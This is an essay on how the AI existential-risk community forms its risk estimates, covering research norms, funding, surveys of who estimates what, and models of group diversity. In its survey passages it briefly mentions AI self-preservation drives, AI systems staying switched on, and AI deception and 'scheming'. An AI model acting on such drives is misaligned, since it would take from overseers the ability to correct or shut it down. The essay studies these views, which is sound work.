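Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI safety research has borrowed its standards from mainstream AI research, where they serve a different purpose. Most AI researchers want to show what a system can do, and they report its average performance. Safety researchers have to rule out certain behavior, even when someone is trying to provoke it. For them, rare failures matter more than the average, because a system that behaves well 99.9% of the time could still be disastrous.

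To find out how far current practice falls short, Navaie looked for five features in ten alignment papers.

| Feature | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification | 0% | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 90% | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 2–40% |

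No paper in the sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie takes this as evidence that independent verification can't be common in the field. The sample was very small, and Navaie coded it alone; a larger study with a second coder is under way. The measure is also strict, because authors can't cite a replication done after their paper appears, though they could have arranged an outside audit before publishing.

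Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could use. The code includes rules about how much to disclose when a result could help someone do harm or when a company wants to keep it secret. It is meant to let outsiders inspect and contest the evidence for a claim, not to certify that any AI system is safe. That purpose is close to what Longino wants from public standards. So far the code is only a proposal, and critics can't hold anyone to a standard until it is shared.

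The code also places the burden of proof on one side, since Navaie wants researchers to scrutinise every claim of safety as though it were false. This makes sense if missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm, but a forecaster who wants an accurate probability has to be just as strict about claims of danger. Transformer quotes a paper which warns that research on AI "scheming" could repeat the mistakes of scientists who hoped, 50 years ago, to show that apes could use language. Its authors take the risk seriously, but they worry that concerned researchers will read too much into a model's behaviour, especially since a small, overlapping group has written most of the papers. If the field adopted Navaie's rule without a matching one for alarming results, it could overestimate the risk.

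People inside and outside the field disagree about which institutions have good standards. In the comments on *Disciplined iconoclasm*, one commenter gave LessWrong's reasoning an A and academia's an A−, complaining that academics would rather be precisely wrong than approximately right. The post's author gave academia an A+ and LessWrong an F.

### Money, reputation and votes

The field seems furthest from equality of authority in its funding. Government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations turn to donors with strong ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to transformative AI, according to an article in Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in the article and still criticised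 the field.

Funders have to judge which research is worth supporting. Inequality becomes a problem in Longino's sense when researchers treat a funder's preferences as evidence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this has happened with the study of models' inner workings. He calls the recent enthusiasm for it misguided and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks is a rival researcher, and the work may be popular because it is promising. But an outsider would struggle to tell which explanation is right, because the money and the enthusiasm arrived together.

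Reputation counts for a lot in a field where many people know one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to deal with people he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. Most employers would probably agree. Relying on personal ties becomes more worrying when colleagues, friends and partners are spread across the AI companies and the organisations meant to scrutinise them, because harsh criticism may then be aimed at a friend.

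Readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum vote posts and comments up or down, and both forums give more weight to the votes of users who have received many upvotes themselves. If an established user's vote counts for six points and a newcomer's for one, ten established users who dislike a post will outweigh fifty newcomers who like it. One could defend this as tempered equality, since having many upvotes may indicate good judgement. But users earn upvotes by pleasing earlier voters, so if those voters share an assumption, people who question it will probably gain influence more slowly.

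There is little sign that voters bury criticism of the movement. Among the posts that link to Cremer's, a call for an independent investigation into whether leading figures knew about the likely fraud at FTX scored 322 points, while a post titled "Effective Altruism: Not as bad as you think" scored 169. But others of these posts discuss why critics within the movement felt they had to use pseudonyms, and anonymous critics presumably fear something that votes don't measure. Upvotes for a critique of the movement's leaders also don't show how voters would treat an argument that the risk from AI is negligible.

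### Would an ordinary academic field do better?

No academic field satisfies Longino's norms completely, and Lee and Schunn describe them as ideal standards. A fair assessment therefore has to compare the AI existential-risk community with existing academic fields.

Navaie credits mainstream AI research with public benchmarks, reproducibility checklists and some review of code and data, but says that little is verified independently and that researchers have few incentives to publish negative results. Because the pilot examined only alignment papers, it doesn't show that other AI papers would have scored higher. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, also quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who believe that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Burrell and Metcalf were introducing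 a journal issue that also examined the culture of AI safety, so their complaint is not a defence of AI safety.

Academics have not always been good at uptake either. Longino reports that researchers who study the genetics of behaviour and those who study social environments dismiss each other as politically motivated. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Academics who rejected the early arguments about AI risk because of who was making them broke Longino's norms too, whatever the merits of those arguments.

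The risk community probably discusses criticism more quickly and publicly than many academic fields do, and it offers prizes for arguments against its own priorities, which few disciplines do. It does worse than an ordinary field at separating people's roles. A historian's referees, for example, are not usually also her friends, her possible future employers and grantees of the same funder. Universities also give some scholars permanent jobs, so that they can displease a funder without losing their income. These safeguards may not work well in a small discipline, but the risk community has often lacked them altogether.

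Members could engage with people outside their community without adopting all the habits of academia. The Stanford workshop brought AI safety researchers together with people who study the fairness and accountability of AI. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued there that a standard argument for worrying about AI also supports wider participation. If people reward a system for pursuing an incomplete measure of what they want, the system may sacrifice whatever they left out, and a narrow group is likely to leave out more.

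A workshop is voluntary, though, and participants can leave without changing anything. A journal editor has more power. She could send a paper on AI extinction to a researcher who doubts that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, and refuse to publish it until the authors answered the reviewer's objections. The authors might keep their estimate, but they would have to explain its basis.

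## Do different groups estimate the risk differently?

Recruiting women or conservatives to estimate the risk from AI would change the average estimate only if their probabilities differed from those of the people already estimating it. If they didn't differ, recruiting them might still be fair.

Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of a panel, and its members' estimates are on average *d* points higher than everyone else's. If the organisers raise its share to *q*, the panel's average rises by

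(*q* − *p*) × *d*.

About 10% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed were women. Increasing that share to half would raise the average estimate by 2 points if women's estimates were 5 points higher than men's, and lower it by 2 points if they were 5 points lower. The formula doesn't account for newcomers changing other people's minds, but it shows that a critic needs to know the size and sign of *d* for each missing group.

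### The white male effect

Dozens of studies had already found that men judge hazards less serious than women do. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz 1994) found a more specific pattern. In the winter of 1992–93, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,512 English-speaking Americans and asked them to rate the risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the public's health, from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). The hazards included smoking, nuclear waste, street drugs and suntanning.

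White men gave an average rating of 2.8, white women and nonwhite men 3.1, and nonwhite women 3.3. White men and white women differed significantly on all 25 hazards, but nonwhite men and women differed on only one, stress. Researchers call this pattern the *white male effect*.

Whether someone was a white man accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's average ratings, a moderate effect. The association hardly weakened when Flynn and colleagues adjusted for education, income, age, politics and whether people had children at home.

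Many white men gave ratings much like everyone else's. To find out which white men accounted for the group's low average, Flynn and colleagues removed those with the lowest scores, one at a time, until the average of the remaining white men matched that of the rest of the sample. This removed 246 of the 616, or 40% (later papers usually report 30%). The 246 were richer, better educated and more often conservative than the other respondents. About 48% of them trusted government and industry to manage the risks of technology, compared with 31% of everyone else. Half of them opposed letting local residents close a nuclear power plant that the residents thought was badly run, compared with a quarter of the others.

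This procedure would pick out a low-scoring subgroup in any group with a low average, so it doesn't prove that these men are a distinct type. Another 124 people, about 14% of the women and nonwhite men, scored in the same range, so the outlook was nearly three times as common among white men as among other people.

Melissa Finucane and her colleagues repeated the research with 1,204 adults, including extra respondents from minority groups, in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000). White men again differed from other groups, but the researchers thought the pattern was more complicated than it had first appeared. For example, Kahan, Braman and colleagues note in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005) that Asian men rated certain risks much as white men did. That could matter for AI research, which Casper and his colleagues described as dominated by white and Asian men. *Gender, race,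 and perceived environmental risk*, a study of Cancer Alley, a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi, also attributed most of the difference to white men who were unusually willing to accept risks.

None of these studies shows who was right. White men were less likely than other people to rate each of the 25 hazards a high risk, including smoking, which kills a great many people, and commercial air travel, which kills very few. Someone who rates every risk lower than his neighbours do will be more accurate about the dangers they exaggerate and less accurate about those they underrate.

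### Knowledge, power or identity?

In *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), Barke and colleagues tested whether women worry more about technology because fewer of them have studied it. They mailed a survey to randomly chosen members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, all in the biological or physical sciences. The men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technology than the women did, and differences in scientific training did not account for the gap.

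Life scientists also saw more risk than physical scientists, and this difference added to the one between men and women. Some respondents may have had a professional interest in the answer, because New Mexico has two nuclear weapons laboratories. The gender difference also extends beyond nuclear technology. Bennett reports in *Risky Business* that researchers at Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis found women scientists saw more risk than their male colleagues in a number of hazards.

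Another explanation is that people see less danger in a world they control and benefit from. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) examined whether people who feel vulnerable or unjustly treated perceive more risk. They did, but gender and race still predicted people's risk ratings after the researchers controlled for those feelings.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) offered a rival explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*. They think people accept or dismiss claims of danger in ways that protect the identity they share with their group. A man whose standing depends on his success in industry has a motive to doubt that industry is poisoning the river, while a neighbour who thinks industrialists have too much power has a motive to believe it.

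To test this, Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 Americans and placed each on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They found that gender and race affected people's perception of risk only in combination with certain worldviews, mainly among white men who were both hierarchical and individualist. Women, black Americans and egalitarian white men had their own identities to protect, and these produced different patterns of worry.

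Not everyone accepts a purely social explanation. The psychologist Margo Wilson told Bennett that young men may have evolved to overlook certain dangers, and that differences between cultures can hide a difference between the sexes. For example, men kill one another far more often than women kill one another in every culture she and Martin Daly had studied, yet women in Chicago kill other women more often than men in England kill other men. But she thought questions about nuclear power were irrelevant to any evolutionary account because the technology is so new. Questions about AI are presumably irrelevant for the same reason.

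If Kahan and colleagues are right, the number of white men in the AI existential-risk community is weak evidence of how its members perceive risk. The white men with the lowest risk ratings in 1994 were disproportionately conservative and trusted the authorities. AE Studio's alignment researchers were mostly progressive, though they valued liberty highly, as an individualist would. They had also chosen, out of worry, to work on a danger that most people were ignoring, so a finding about the average white man is a poor guide to how the men among them perceive risk.

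Identity, like money, could still bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. An engineer may dismiss warnings because he is proud of the models he builds, and a safety researcher may believe them because her friends do.

### Men and women who work on AI

The best comparison of men and women within AI comes from the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, and 5,410 members of the American public.

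Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Larger shares of the men also felt more excited than concerned about AI (53% against 30%) and thought it would benefit them personally (81% against 64%). Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The difference between men and women was therefore larger among the experts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that women worry because they lack knowledge.

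These percentages imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the share expecting a positive effect would have been about 50% instead of 56%. That change is noticeable but small compared with the difference between experts and the public. Women who worked on AI were more optimistic than men who didn't.

Part of the gap may reflect what men and women in AI work on. The 21 conferences covered ethics, policy and social science as well as engineering, and women may have been more common at some than at others. Views also differed by employer, with six in ten experts at universities having little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Simple percentages can't separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of being, for example, a sociologist at a university.

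McClain and colleagues could not report the views of black and Hispanic experts separately because too few replied. The fewer people from a group enter a field, the harder it is to find out whether they would judge its questions differently.

### Worry is not a probability

Someone can expect AI to be bad for the country without expecting it to kill everyone. Suppose an engineer thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and a 90% chance of ending disease and poverty. He might well tell a survey like Pew's that he expects a positive effect. A colleague who thinks AI will spread lies and put people out of work, but puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, would answer "negative". She would appear more pessimistic in the survey, although his estimate of the extinction risk is 100 times hers.

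Most of the worries that McClain and colleagues asked about have nothing to do with extinction. About 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group about biased decisions. The public was much more worried than the experts about job losses (56% against 25%) and about losing human connection (57% against 37%). Some of the field's harshest critics, such as Gebru and Torres, think that AI companies are doing serious harm now and regard talk of superhuman machines as a distraction from that harm. Including more people who share their view could both make a panel more worried about AI and lower its estimate of the extinction risk.

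The older studies of risk perception have a similar weakness, because a respondent who calls a hazard a "high health risk" may think that harm is likely, that it would be severe, or that nobody should have to put up with it. The philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin pointed out to Bennett that two people can agree that a fatal accident has a probability of 0.9 and still disagree about whether to take the chance. Respondents may also be objecting to who is in charge. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* reports that some concerns about climate engineering are more about oversight than safety.

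Even explicit probabilities can refer to very different events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

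These figures include catastrophes far smaller than extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, and a million people are about one in 8,000 of those now alive. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance to such a catastrophe and almost none to extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they answered.

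### Safety researchers, other researchers and forecasters

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared people by the work they do. "P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

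| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

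The three groups differed little on whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself. They disagreed much more about whether people could switch it off and whether existing methods could produce AGI. Longino wants critics to examine background assumptions like these, and people in different jobs evidently hold different ones. A panel with more academics would probably include more doubters on both points, which would lower its estimate of the risk.

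The safety researchers' averages should be read with caution. They are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship. Field also collected the answers before the 2026 models appeared, and some of the academics may since have changed their minds about existing methods.

Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind AI safety. About 63% of all respondents knew little or nothing about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that better explanations would help, and they might. But people who find a danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, so the correlation doesn't show that the less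 concerned respondents would become more concerned if they learned more.

Not all AI researchers outside the community are sceptics. The research group AI Impacts surveys thousands of people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes. In the group's first survey, in 2016, researchers from Asia expected it to take about 30 years for machines to outperform people at every task, while those from North America expected it to take about 74. An earlier date leaves less time to prepare, but someone who expects powerful AI soon may also expect it to be safe.

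Superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, are the clearest example of a group whose estimates of extinction risk differ from those of AI experts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, they and various experts forecast catastrophes and tried for months to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%, about one-eighth as high. Saeri and colleagues summarise the tournament's result as roughly 3%, which is the AI experts' median.

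The result means that a panel's estimate could change severalfold depending on how many superforecasters the organisers invited, even if the proportion of women stayed the same. Each group's accuracy on questions that already have answers is a separate matter.

People from the same demographic group also disagree enormously about the risk. Field mentions Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Both are male computer scientists who have worked on AI for many years.

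### Engagement and demography

Within effective altruism, people's priorities seem to depend more on how involved they are in the movement than on their demographics. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports Rethink Priorities' analysis of how about 1,850 respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists ranked causes. Engagement with the movement was by far the strongest predictor. Highly engaged people gave more priority to AI risk and animal welfare, while less engaged people gave more to climate change and global poverty. Women and non-binary people rated climate change, mental health and global poverty somewhat higher than men did, but these differences were small compared with those between more and less engaged members.

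Even the strongest difference was not huge. Highly engaged respondents would have given 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 35.0% for respondents as a whole. The survey also measured priorities, not probability estimates, and a longtermist might put AI first while thinking a catastrophe unlikely.

Engagement may change people's priorities, since members read the same forums and talk to one another. Or people who already worry about AI may become more engaged because the movement shares their concern. Ballan reports two associations that fit either explanation. AI risk was a higher priority for people who accepted longtermism and a lower one for people who tended to defer to mainstream experts.

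The small difference between men and women in this survey is compatible with the large one Pew found. Everyone surveyed had already been drawn to effective altruism, and a woman who thought its priorities absurd would probably never have joined. So the survey can't show what women outside the movement think about AI. It suggests, though, that recruiting more women through the movement's usual channels would bring in people who mostly agree with the men already there.

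### Which way would each group move the estimate?

The table gives a best guess at how the average estimate of extinction risk would change if each group contributed more to it.

| Group | How its members differ | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Women who work on AI | Much less optimistic about AI's effects | Up, if their pessimism extends to extinction |
| Black and Hispanic AI researchers | Too few to compare; nonwhite Americans rated other hazards higher in 1994 | Unknown, perhaps up |
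| The general public | Far less optimistic than experts | Unknown |
| Researchers from Asia | Expected human-level AI sooner in 2016 | Unknown |
| Conservatives | More common among white men who rate hazards low | Perhaps down |
| Less engaged effective altruists | Give AI risk lower priority | Perhaps down |
| Academic and industry AI researchers | More inclined to think catastrophic risks overstated | Down |
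| Superforecasters | Median of 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts | Down |

Most of the groups that differ demographically from the community would raise the estimate, if they changed it predictably at all, while the groups that differ in their assumptions or training would mostly lower it. The evidence for lowering it is more direct. Only the superforecasters' row compares probabilities of extinction, but the academics and engineers at least answered a question about catastrophic risks. The case for raising it depends on general attitudes to AI, or on what Americans thought about pesticides and nuclear waste more than thirty years ago.

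The row for conservatives is especially uncertain, because their views on AI don't follow the older pattern closely. In Pew's survey of the public, most Republicans (55%) and most Democrats (64%) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

Making a panel more diverse can raise or lower its average estimate of the risk, depending on who is added. Suppose a panel of 100 members of the risk community has an average estimate of 10%. Adding 50 women from elsewhere in AI whose estimates average 14% would raise the panel's average to about 11%. Adding 50 superforecasters who average 0.4% instead would lower it to about 7%, and adding both groups would lower it to between 8% and 9%.

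## Would wider participation make the estimates more accurate?

Raising a panel's average estimate of the risk from AI makes it more accurate only if the estimate was too low, and the reverse is true for lowering it.

Feminist epistemologists have offered two reasons to expect wider participation to improve science, which Jeong (2024) compares as causal theories in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*. The first is the standpoint theorists' claim that socially subordinated people have an advantage in knowledge. The second is that a mixed group does better than a uniform one even if none of its members knows more than anyone else. Most of the relevant mathematics concerns the second reason, and people have often overstated what it shows.

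### When a different opinion helps

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and they say 20, 24 and 28. Their average is 24, which is 14 too high, so its squared error is 196. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates.

The variance measures how far the estimates lie from their own average. The equation holds because each person's error is the difference between her estimate and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. When we average the squared errors, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the group's average add up to zero. In the example, the individual squared errors are 100, 196 and 324, which average 206.7. Subtracting the variance of 10.7 gives 196, the squared error of the group's average.

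Now suppose a fourth person joins.

| Fourth estimate | New average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 206.7 | 10.7 | 196 |
| 4 | 19 | 164 | 83 | 81 |
| 24 | 24 | 204 | 8 | 196 |
| 40 | 28 | 380 | 56 | 324 |

The person who says 40 adds variety but makes the average much worse, because her error is in the same direction as the others' and larger. The person who says 4 improves the average because her error is in the opposite direction. Even a poor estimator can help in this way, since someone who said −30 would be further from the truth than anyone else in the group but would bring the average to 10.5. A newcomer who said 15 would also help, because she would be less wrong than the others.

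Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls the equation the Diversity Prediction Theorem and illustrates it with seven forecasts of the order in which American football players would be picked in the 2005 draft. The forecasters' total squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. Their forecasts had a variance of 102.9, so the averaged forecast had a squared error of 34.4, lower than any single forecaster's. He concludes that diversity matters as much as individual ability.

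The mathematician Álvaro Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that nobody can increase the variance while keeping the individual errors fixed, since both depend on the same estimates. In one of his examples, the variance more than triples and the squared error of the average grows more than fortyfold. He is right, as the person who says 40 also shows. Page seems to accept the point in a later book, which Romaniega quotes, where he says that picking the three most diverse students to make a forecast would make even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

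When the true risk is small, errors on the low side can't do much to offset errors on the high side, because nobody can forecast a probability below zero. If the true risk were 1% and three panellists said 10%, a fourth who said 0% would bring the average down only to 7.5%. The result also depends on how the organisers average small probabilities. The ordinary average of 0.1%, 1% and 10% is 3.7%, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 1%. The equation holds on either scale, but the choice of scale can change the published figure more than adding a panellist would.

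### Does diversity beat ability?

Besides averaging their estimates, people can combine what they know by working on a problem together, each improving on what the last person did. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated this and found that teams of randomly selected problem solvers did better than teams of the best individual performers. Page later summarised this as "diversity trumps ability", and people have used the finding to defend diversity policies in universities, companies and the armed forces.

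The simulated problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height that represents how good an answer it is. A problem solver is a list of three numbers, say 3, 7 and 12. It checks the point three ahead and moves there if it is higher. Then it tries seven ahead, then twelve, and repeats the list until none of the numbers leads to a higher point. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the team stops when no member can find a higher point.

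*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation on 1,000 rings. Teams of the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.53, while random teams reached 94.82 and won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers on any one ring tend to use the same numbers, so they get stuck in the same places. On one ring, for example, all nine of the best solvers had both a 4 and a 12 in their lists.

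Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. Page gives four conditions for it: the problem must be hard enough that nobody always solves it, everyone must have some relevant ability, every answer except the best must be one that somebody can improve on, and the teams must be fairly large and drawn from a large pool. He compared the theorem's certainty to that of Pythagoras's theorem.

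The mathematician Abigail Thompson severely criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found a counterexample to the theorem as stated. An extra assumption about ties fixes the problem, but she argued that the repaired theorem has almost no content. It assumes that the best solver sometimes fails, that all the solvers together always succeed, and that any number of copies of the best solver do no better than one. It follows immediately that the whole pool beats a team of copies.

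The proof's way of selecting teams can fill a team with copies of one solver. Thompson pictures six solvers as the faces of a die. If you roll it 50 times, the resulting team will almost certainly include all six. If you roll it 10,000 times and keep the best 50 results, you will almost certainly have 50 copies of the best solver. The first team wins, but no employer chooses between job applicants in this way. In Thompson's example, ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, whereas ten people would probably divide up the work.

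Thompson also reproduced the simulation but doubted that diversity explained the result. Hong and Page measured diversity by how often two lists differed, position by position. Teams she assembled to have the highest possible score on this measure did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that randomness was helping, as it does in many algorithms. She added that one could just as well call the measure "hostility" and advise employers to hire people who dislike one another.

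Grim and colleagues think Thompson was wrong about randomness. By Hong and Page's measure, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are as different as two lists can be, although they contain the same numbers. Grim and colleagues instead built teams whose lists covered as many different numbers as possible, and these teams clearly beat randomly chosen ones. So in the simulation, a team benefits when its members can try different things. Her criticism of the theorem is much harder to answer.

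But Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the kind of problem. On a completely random ring, a solver that does well is just lucky, because its numbers are no better than any others on the next ring. When they made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, the best solvers on one ring tended to do well on others too, which is closer to what we mean by expertise. Past a certain smoothness, teams of the best solvers narrowly beat random teams. Random teams did better again when the solvers had a wider range of numbers to choose from.

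Romaniega proves a theorem in which the able team always does better than the diverse one. He assumes that the able team has little variety but never makes an answer worse, while the diverse team has one member who sometimes does and stops if its members keep reversing one another's changes. These assumptions determine the result in advance about as much as Hong and Page's did. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the original models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

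These results are even less useful for estimating the risk of extinction, because every solver in the model can see how good each answer is. When one team member finds a better answer, the others recognise it and work from there. Engineers looking for a way to detect deception in an AI system might be in roughly the same position, since they can test each other's methods. But if one forecaster replaces another's estimate of 10% with 2%, nobody can tell whether the new estimate is more accurate.

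The model also concerns differences in how people think. University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained when the study came out that these were not necessarily differences of race, gender or age. Page argues that the two kinds of difference often go together, because experience partly shapes how people think. That may not be true among people who study AI risk. Women already in the effective altruism movement differ only slightly from its men in their priorities, whereas safety researchers and academics disagree strongly about whether people could switch off a dangerous system.

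### Who hears whose evidence

A group can also go wrong because everyone sees the same misleading evidence at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in simulations published in 2007 and 2010. The simulated agents are like doctors choosing between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better, shares her results with the colleagues she is in touch with, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

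Suppose the new treatment really works 55% of the time. A doctor who tries it on ten patients will still see four or fewer successes about a quarter of the time. If several doctors have bad luck early on and everyone hears about it, they may all go back to the old treatment. Nobody collects more data on the new one, so nobody finds out they were wrong. Doctors who don't hear the bad news carry on testing. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections reached the truth more often, although they took longer.

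His example was the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea for about thirty years. However, Sarita Rosenstock and her colleagues later showed that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, the investigators are few and each collects little data. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* similarly reports that reducing a network's connections can help on complex tasks, and that the right number of connections depends on the people and the problem.

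Zollman assumed that everyone reports honestly and believes what others report. Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, changed the second assumption. In her model, a dominant group ignores or discounts what a marginalised group reports, while the marginalised group listens to everyone. The marginalised group ends up with several advantages in knowledge.

Part of the explanation is the amount of evidence each group uses. Suppose there are twelve dominant investigators and six marginalised ones, and each reports ten trials. A dominant investigator who ignores the marginalised group learns from 120 trials, while a marginalised investigator, who uses both groups' reports, learns from 180. Wu offers this as one possible explanation of the inversion thesis that Wylie defends, and it does not depend on anyone in the model having a special kind of insight.

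The advantage depends on the assumptions that only one group ignores the other and that the marginalised group can run experiments as well as anyone else. Both assumptions often fail. Real marginalised people may lack the money or training to run experiments. In a *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* on Wu's work, Zollman discussed how hard it is to tell whether a network model applies to a particular social system.

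It is hard to tell which group of AI researchers would have the advantage in Wu's model, because people disagree about who is ignoring whom. When most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, alignment researchers still read mainstream machine learning, so they might have had the advantage. A critic who studies the harm AI does now and reads the safety literature without being read in return could claim it for the same reason. But researchers in each camp have complained that the other doesn't read their work, and if both are right, neither has the advantage. An organiser could investigate this by checking which papers each group cites.

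The model also requires repeated trials, which are impossible for extinction. It could apply to a smaller question, such as how often a particular safeguard fails. In that case, Zollman's result suggests some caution about bringing everyone together in one workshop, because an early mistake could spread to the whole field. It may be better for separate groups to make their own estimates before comparing them.

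### What happens in real groups

The evidence from actual teams is mixed. Page says that whether diversity improves a team's performance depends on several things, particularly whether its members believe it will. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity has mattered more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability has tended to matter more for difficult technical problems. Forecasting AI risk involves both kinds of work.

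The kind of diversity matters too. In 2007, Sujin and Irwin Horwitz combined the results of many team studies and found that teams did better when their members differed in education, expertise or job. They found no significant relationship between performance and differences in gender, race or age. These results are averages, so demographic differences could still help or hurt in some cases.

In 2006 the psychologist Samuel Sommers published an experiment that is closer to what Longino had in mind. He showed mock juries the trial of a black defendant and had them deliberate. Some juries were all white and others had four white members and two black ones. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information, partly because their white members cited more facts from the trial, and made fewer mistakes about them, than white jurors in all-white groups. Wider participation thus made jurors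 more accurate about facts that anyone could check against the trial. Race was also obviously relevant to the case, as it may not be to a discussion of machine learning.

Stinson and Vlaad infer from the research on programmers that a newcomer's effect depends on how they differ from the existing team. They add that a marginalised group may need a critical mass before others will listen to it. One woman on a panel of twenty alignment researchers might therefore affect the average less than if she estimated independently, because she may adjust her estimate to fit in.

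Mark Burgman and his colleagues, who study expert elicitation, reported in 2011 that experts largely agreed on which of them would give the best answers, but that these rankings poorly predicted how well each expert did. They recommended consulting broadly defined groups of experts, asking structured questions and giving feedback. The Delphi method that Saeri and colleagues used is one way to do this. Its anonymity is meant to keep participants from deferring to the most eminent person in the group. Saeri and colleagues stress that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

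Status is therefore a weak reason to exclude people, but it doesn't follow that demography is a good reason to include them. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that people who were good at forecasting world politics tended to reason well, be open-minded and know more about politics. They also updated their forecasts more often. An organiser can test for all of these directly.

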